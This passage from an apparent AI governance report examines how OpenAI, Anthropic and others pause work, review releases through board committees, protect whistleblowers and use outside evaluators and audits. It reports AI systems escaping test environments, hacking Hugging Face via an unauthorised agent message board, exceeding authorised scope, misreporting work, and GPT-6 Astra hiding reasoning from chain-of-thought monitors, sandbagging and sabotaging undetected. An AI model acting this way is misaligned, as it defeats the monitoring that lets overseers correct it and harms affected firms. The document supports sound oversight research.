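The same is true of the second halt. On 20 September a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to a report by the Chinese technology news site ITHome on OpenAI's November account of its safety practices.

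When OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had strayed outside its authorised scope and fallen short in how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily, and said the new model was less "lazy" than earlier ones (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Her explanation was much more specific than the one OpenAI gave for its pauses. But under the 2025 framework, the head of safety systems can make the final decision only if the chief executive delegates it, and Jain did not say whether Altman had done so.

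These accounts barely mention directors. The board's safety committee cleared GPT-6 Astra for release, but OpenAI has not said what part, if any, directors played in the pauses or in shelving GPT-6.1. They may well have received briefings or pressed for the delays in private. In its November account, OpenAI wrote that staff carry out a safety review at each stage of a model's life, and that their conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the board committee's oversight. The word "may" allows for decisions that never reach the advisory group or a director.

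Who allowed the work to restart matters more than who stopped it, because a mistaken restart could repeat the accident, while a mistaken pause wastes money and time. OpenAI has described the technical conditions for restarting its largest training run in August, but has not said who judged that the company had met them. Outsiders would learn more about whether anyone independent checked the decision from that name than from another list of safeguards.

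Anthropic was one of two other developers that held back work in 2026. It paused some of its training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Its policy left this decision to the company, so the pause is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes stop work without a pledge requiring it to. However, pausing some environments is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a whole model, which is what the old pledge covered.

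Meta delayed a model in Muse, the series that replaced Llama. Because Zuckerberg has voting control of the company, the delay is better evidence of what he was willing to accept than of any check on him.

### Stops that staff can order

People well below the chief executive now make some of the most urgent decisions at OpenAI. A system monitors advanced models as they train and work, and pages the safety, security and research teams if a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that the model is dangerous.

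This is a stronger safety rule than the one for releases, where a divided or uncertain advisory group cannot delay the chief executive. It also worked fairly quickly in September, when the system flagged the model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

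Staff on call can stop a single task in minutes, but this is a limited safeguard because they do not appear to have the authority to keep a whole model out of use, and their managers can reverse their decisions.

For some internal work at OpenAI, users can restart a model after a safety monitor pauses it. In July the company suspended internal access to a model that could work for long periods without supervision, after it had taken actions its users did not want. OpenAI said it restored access with a monitor that pauses suspicious sessions and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm seems false. The user probably understands the task best, but also wants to finish it.

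## Board committees that can stop a release

Executives can overrule staff who object to a model, so some developers have a board committee to oversee safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest published powers of any at the large American developers. It can halt a release even when the company's own rules would allow it, and its chair has testified that it formally asked for delays twice. But its deliberations are confidential, and its powers are clearest at release, which is too late to prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

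### From Altman's committee to the Foundation's

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. The directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman led it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*. The committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was helping to assess procedures he was responsible for as chief executive.

The committee spent 90 days reviewing those procedures, and OpenAI announced the outcome that September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee, apparently to address concerns about conflicts of interest (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Zico Kolter became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

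During the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the committee to stay with the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, rather than move to the company. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reports Kolter as saying that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. The agreements also made that authority harder to remove quietly, because the Foundation must now give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to it.

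### Delay, halt or approve?

Published descriptions of the committee's power differ in ways that would matter in a dispute.

| Source | What the committee can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024 | With the full board, delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Review the chief executive's decision and demand information; the full board can reverse the decision |
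| California's memorandum, October 2025 | Use an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and require precautions up to and including halting a release |
| Kolter, November 2025 | "Request delays" until the company has taken certain precautions |

A delay lasts until someone judges that the company has dealt with the concerns, while a halt has no set end. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee can halt a model even if it is below every risk threshold, so managers cannot overcome an objection by showing that they followed the Preparedness Framework. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the same power and calls the committee a "critical decision maker".

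An approval right would be stronger still, because the company would have to wait until the committee approved a release. Suppose managers brief the members on Monday about a model due out on Thursday, and the members still have questions on Wednesday night. If they can only halt releases, the model goes out on Thursday unless they agree to stop it.

California's memorandum does not specify which of these applies. It describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring and leaves the details to a contract between the charity and the company. OpenAI had to give the attorney general a copy but has not made the contract public, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The campaign's lawyers therefore don't know which decisions count as safety and security actions, and ask, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

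The committee does not have the final say under any of these descriptions. The Foundation's board gave the committee its powers and can change them after notifying California. Most of that board also governs the company. The company's own directors have less freedom to resist, because its charter allows them to consider only the mission on safety issues, including when they respond to the committee's decisions. They could not lawfully refuse a delay on grounds of cost.

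Not For Private Gain points out that, by September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework to include the committee's power to halt a release. Employees who followed the framework exactly might not realise that a release needed further approval after the chief executive's.

### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has described the committee's reviews only in outline. The most important one so far concerned GPT-6 Astra.

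By the time a model reaches the committee, staff should have written reports on its capabilities and safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation. The material the committee receives is not public, but OpenAI's published results give an idea of what the directors had to weigh. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

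But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. Astra had more control over this text than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

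The worrying monitoring findings make Astra's good results on behaviour less reassuring, because a model that can hide its intentions may also look well behaved in tests. In its report on Astra's tests, OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A careful director could have accepted that answer or asked for another month of testing.

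The members receive briefings from management and have what OpenAI calls "regular engagement" with its safety and security teams. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said that its requests for more information before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback.

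This testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the company. Two formal requests for delays are some evidence. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to be worth contesting. Kolter's testimony left it unclear when and why the committee had asked for the delays. In November 2025 he had refused to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential, so the public learned of the delays only through a lawsuit.

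The committee did not stop the release of Astra, which came only two days after OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical rating. The members may have followed the tests for weeks, so the short gap does not necessarily mean they rushed the review. OpenAI did not disclose in its posts when the committee met, whether it voted, or whether anyone dissented. The committee may have required OpenAI to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a few testers, or management may have planned that limit itself.

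OpenAI published its test results, and company officials explained the Critical rating on a call with journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. The committee's reasons remained private. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking why OpenAI had deployed a model that it knew was better at evading accountability, weeks after its agents had hacked other firms. The letter also included a question about the committee. A one-page decision giving the date, the evidence the members had seen and any conditions they had set would answer many of these questions without revealing technical secrets.

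After a release, the committee receives reports on how the model behaves in use. It is unclear whether the committee could order OpenAI to withdraw a model that customers already have, because California's memorandum refers to "halting the release", which might not cover a recall.

### Part-time members with other jobs

If nobody else has joined or left, the committee has five members, all part-time. Kolter heads a university department and D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also vote on the company's board, so if the committee decides by simple majority, they can outvote the two members who do not.

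Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, has the most direct experience of testing whether advanced models are dangerous. He announced his appointment six days after Astra's release, so he could not have helped to clear it as a member.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He called these numbers subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He added that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

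OpenAI's charity deserves credit for appointing someone who holds these views. As one of five members, he cannot stop a release alone, but he can ask questions that the others might not think of, such as whether a monitor would catch a model that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. A general or a company lawyer may be just as willing to say no, but would find it harder to tell when a technical answer was evasive.

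Christiano works for the government at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. His recusal should keep him from seeing competitors' confidential test results, but the government loses one of its most experienced evaluators for the work he knows best.

The OpenAI Foundation's announcement does not mention any recusal at OpenAI. The committee might have to decide whether to hold back a model that the government wants to use, and Christiano would then be voting on a matter that affects his other employer. This is a milder conflict than owning shares, but a government that buys AI systems does not always favour caution.

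### Evidence from the people under review

Five part-time directors cannot test a model themselves, so they depend on evidence from the managers and staff whose work they review. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he co-wrote Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money.

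In testimony quoted in the same report, Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, called the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit isn't meant to do, so he may just have worded it loosely. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can halt the company's releases.

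OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and tools it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore ask for a small team to test models for the committee and report only to it. The team would be more useful if its members did not later have to return to the managers whose work they had checked.

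Management also decides which teams produce the evidence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in 2026, having already dissolved two other safety groups. It had moved its safety work back into the research division in July, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left then. Two years earlier, OpenAI had moved a previous head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a job working on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

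Safety staff who work next to the people building models may hear of problems sooner. But directors benefit from a separate team whose main job is to look for dangers and whose budget does not depend on a launch. It is unclear whether breaking up such a team counts as a safety action that needs the committee's approval.

### Accidents before release

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the committee had no release to stop. Not For Private Gain describes several moments in the preceding weeks when someone outside the testing team might have intervened. The agents had been using an unauthorised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the attack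 followed that weekend.

Formally, the committee's remit covers this period, because it oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". Its approval right might even extend to how OpenAI tests dangerous models. But halting a release is the strongest measure the California memorandum specifies, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

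Part-time directors could not have watched the agents hour by hour, but they could have set a rule in advance, such as requiring that whenever a model gets out of its test environment, testing stops until someone outside the testing team has approved a restart and the committee's chair has heard about it. If staff had applied such a rule to the crash on 4 July, a director would have known before the tests resumed. The rule would have to apply automatically, because OpenAI's staff noticed the message board in May but did not understand its significance.

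Christiano's main worry also concerns what happens inside a company. He thinks developers might fully automate AI research within anything from several months to several years, and that algorithms could then improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Much of that progress could happen between two releases, so the committee could miss the most dangerous stage if it mainly reviewed models that were about to go to customers.

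### Committees at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report published by KSL on the company's October 2026 prospectus. The members are Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan has relevant experience because a drug company cannot sell a medicine until regulators accept the evidence from its trials. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they probably depend on Anthropic's staff even more than OpenAI's committee depends on staff there.

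Reuters did not report that the two could stop a release themselves. They could take an objection to the full board, which can overrule management and has a majority appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They could plausibly halt a release this way, though more slowly than a committee with its own veto could.

The closest equivalent committees at Alphabet and Meta have no stated power to stop a model's release. Giving them a veto would have only a limited effect, because the founders could replace the directors who used it.

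### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

Directors who depend on managers for evidence need other ways to hear from staff. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, published a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote on X that a manager told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

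Mikita Balesni, who was also involved in the investigation, wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). The three say in their letter that he was working on commitments between AI companies to keep models monitorable. They add that he had discussed this work with board members and executives and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

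Jasmine Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with other organisations. They also denied leaking information about a less monitorable model design to the press.

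OpenAI first said the three safety researchers it had fired had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. On 9 October its research leaders added that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". In a statement quoted by Financial Express, they said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They also said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they did not specify what the three had done.

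Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect and may have good reasons not to publish the findings of a personnel investigation. But if Korbak's account of his dismissal is accurate, nobody told him which conversations had broken the rules. His former colleagues would then have reason to be nervous around outside evaluators, even if OpenAI had a strong case against him.

The committee is better placed than anyone else to settle the question. Its members could read the investigation's findings, interview both sides and tell staff whether the company's explanation is accurate, without publishing the details. They could ask their fellow directors whether Balesni had discussed his work with them. But the public reply of 9 October came from OpenAI's research leaders, who had an interest in defending the dismissals.

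### What whistleblower law protects

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that AI workers lacked whistleblower protection. They wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome companies' financial incentives (NBC Los Angeles). California passed an AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025. OpenAI lobbied against the law but by August 2026 was arguing that it should go further, according to Fortune (2026).

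SB 53 protects employees of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

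An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. In a lawsuit, OpenAI would therefore have to produce evidence of any breach of trust it cited as the reason.

The three researchers would probably count as protected employees. Korbak's warnings to his managers could qualify if he reasonably believed that losing the ability to monitor models created a danger of catastrophe. Conversations with METR are less clearly covered, because the law does not list private evaluators among those to whom employees may safely report. This gap is awkward because developers are promising such evaluators more access, and staff who often talk to them would have little protection for doing so.

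SB 53 also requires large developers to let protected employees report concerns anonymously, and to share the reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. At OpenAI the reports should also reach Kolter, because he has a right to the information directors regularly receive. But quarterly sharing can be too slow. The agents' message board appeared on 12 May and the attack on Hugging Face came two months later, so even if an employee had reported the message board the day it appeared, the directors might not have seen the report until after the attack.

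## Periodic reviews, audits and outside evaluators

A warning from staff may take three months to reach an AI company's directors, and managers control most of the other evidence the directors see. Regular checks by people who did not make the original decision can fill some of that gap. Current reviewers and evaluators cannot stop a release themselves, but they supply evidence to executives and directors who can. Their usefulness depends on how freely they can investigate and report, and on whether they finish before the release decision.

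### Four kinds of check

A risk report is a developer's periodic written assessment of the risks its systems pose and whether its safeguards are adequate. Internal auditors are employees who test whether the developer's controls work, and who report to the board instead of the managers they examine. External auditors come from another organisation and compare the developer's practices with a standard. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff.

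| Check | Who commissions it | Access | Who receives the result | Must anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Executives | Whatever the company's staff can see | Executives, then directors and the public | No |
| Internal audit | The board | Potentially the whole company | The board | Only under directors' general duty to monitor |
| External audit | The company, sometimes because a law requires it | Depends on the contract or law | The company, sometimes a regulator or the public | Only if a law or contract says so |
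| Embedded evaluator | The company | Close to an employee's | The company and, after redactions, the public | No |

Financial audits have more force than outside evaluations of AI models. A listed American company must file audited accounts, so it soon gets into trouble with regulators and lenders if its auditor refuses to approve them. An AI developer can still release a model that its evaluator thinks is dangerous. But a written finding of a serious failure would strengthen a Caremark claim against directors who ignored it.

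### How Anthropic writes a risk report

Anthropic began with a pilot report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by other Anthropic staff and one by the nonprofit METR.

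Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has required a risk report every three to six months. Under the July version of the policy, Anthropic prepares each one in five steps:

1. Its specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for gaps in the methods and evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether development and release plans are acceptable.
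4. They send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
5. The company publishes a version with redactions.

Directors therefore normally see the report after the officers have made their decision. Reviewers in a full external review receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so directors may finish their own review before they see the reviewers' comments. Anthropic says it will try to complete external reviews before the board and trust conduct theirs, and may later require this.

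At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. This is a useful safeguard because many of them would notice a false claim about their own work, and they can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

### What the reviewers found

METR has examined several of these reports. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March 2026, about three weeks after the first version, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions on 12 March.

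METR was harsher about the next report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. In May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, but it agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests of the model.

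METR in effect told Anthropic that its conclusion was right but its reasons were inadequate. METR expected the company to correct the public text, so the review probably improved the report. There is no public evidence that a review of this kind has changed a decision to train or release a model.

Anthropic's second regular report came out on 14 August and covered its models as of 15 July, the longest delay its policy allows. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Regular reports force a company to revisit old claims like this one,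 although eleven months is a long time for a safeguard to have a gap.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR had much more access for the section on automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

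METR published that opinion on 5 November, 113 days after the date it referred to. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic chose to have these reports reviewed. Its policy requires a full external review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

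The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare that a report meets the second condition. The first condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its models, and the evidence in late 2026 was very close to the threshold. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic could answer that 1.9 is less than two, or that a year of benchmark scores is too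 little to establish a trend.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. When Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trustees had not requested a review of the August report. They may have thought METR's voluntary work was enough. But this is one of the few powers the trust can use without replacing a director or provoking the founders, and it had little to lose by making a request.

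### What outsiders may publish

Between mid-August and late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's report, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain in general terms what was missing.

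Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the cuts make it harder for others to check METR's findings. He argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would give competitors "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That would increase the danger METR was worried about. His argument is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the most alarming discoveries, so the public will tend to see the least evidence about those.

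In a pilot study in early 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could redact confidential material or withdraw, but METR did not need their approval for the final text of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The right to withdraw still gives a company considerable power, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has to think about how the company will react.

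METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, acknowledged this pressure after they investigated the Hugging Face attack. The two-day visit OpenAI had planned grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

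### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI used the phrase "editorial independence". Yet according to Reuters' sources, as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions.

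Ten days later Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

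Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says new partners need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship, but evaluators also have good reason to be agreeable during this trial period.

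Payment creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. METR accepts no payment from developers, although they give it free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million from donors in six months, an amount few evaluators could raise.

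OpenAI had moved more slowly. In October, two weeks after joining the White House accord that called for outside assessors, it was still finalising contracts with them. It did let one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its agents, and they found several new weaknesses. The exercise was useful, but it was brief and limited to one subject, much less than the continuing access Altman had promised.

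Preparing for an outside check can also uncover problems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computers during tests, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts that METR, an outside evaluator, had asked to see, Anthropic staff came across a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

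### What an internal auditor would add

Embedded evaluators know the models well, but their first loyalty is not to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2023 paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, that developers also need auditors who report directly to directors. These auditors could find controls that are not applied in practice, give the board a more accurate idea of the risks and take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett also acknowledged that audits slow work down, that senior managers can win over the auditors, and that an audit's quality depends on the people doing it.

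An internal auditor would not need to understand the models better than the researchers do. After OpenAI's agents crashed a server in July 2026, for example, an auditor could have asked who approved restarting the tests and what they had read before deciding.

Anthropic's policy includes two checks that resemble audits. The company regularly reviews how it carries out the policy, though the policy does not require those reviewers to report to the board. About once a year, it also commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed its main procedures. The outside reviewers assess compliance, not "substantive outcomes", so they could confirm that the right officers approved a risk report on time without assessing the report's quality.

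Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors proposed a more demanding approach in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), which defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels are helpful because companies use words such as "audit" and "independent" for very different amounts of work. Six people with staff access for months can support stronger conclusions than one reviewer who reads a report, though METR still falls short of the top level because it was not given access to model designs.

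Even a perfectly independent auditor would have to rely on immature tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood said it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. This matters because a group of agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. Auditors can answer other questions more reliably, such as whether the monitoring was switched on and who could turn it off.

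### Ratings based on public evidence

Outsiders with no access can still compare companies' published policies. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored developers on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. For the December 2025 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on AI, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly worse.

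The two ratings have the same leaders but differ on Google DeepMind, which SaferAI placed just below Meta and the institute's panel placed well above it. The ratings measure different things. Both depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a developer can improve its score by publishing a better policy without changing how it makes decisions.

The ratings are also a weak guide to what will happen next. OpenAI had one of the two best grades about seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had the other shortly before it gave up its pledge to pause, though a C+ was never a promise of safety. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, wants the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Graders can do this only if someone with access verifies the results first.

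### What governments require

California's SB 53 sets deadlines but does not require an outside audit. Large developers must review their published safety frameworks at least once a year. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that discloses how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This last duty is especially useful because it covers models the public may never see.

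New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. A company would then no longer be able to legally avoid an audit by not inviting an auditor.

The effect of state enforcement depends largely on which promises a company makes enforceable. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate framework for meeting legal requirements. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic's framework for being weaker than its main policy and lacking binding rules on internal use. If Calvin is right, a state that holds Anthropic to its legal framework will miss some of the company's most important commitments. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill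 that would override significant parts of state law. The state duties could therefore change before the first Illinois audit.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send reports on their riskiest models to the EU's AI Office. They agree to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. They must also assign someone to give the board assurance that risk management works, which is close to the internal audit Schuett recommended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

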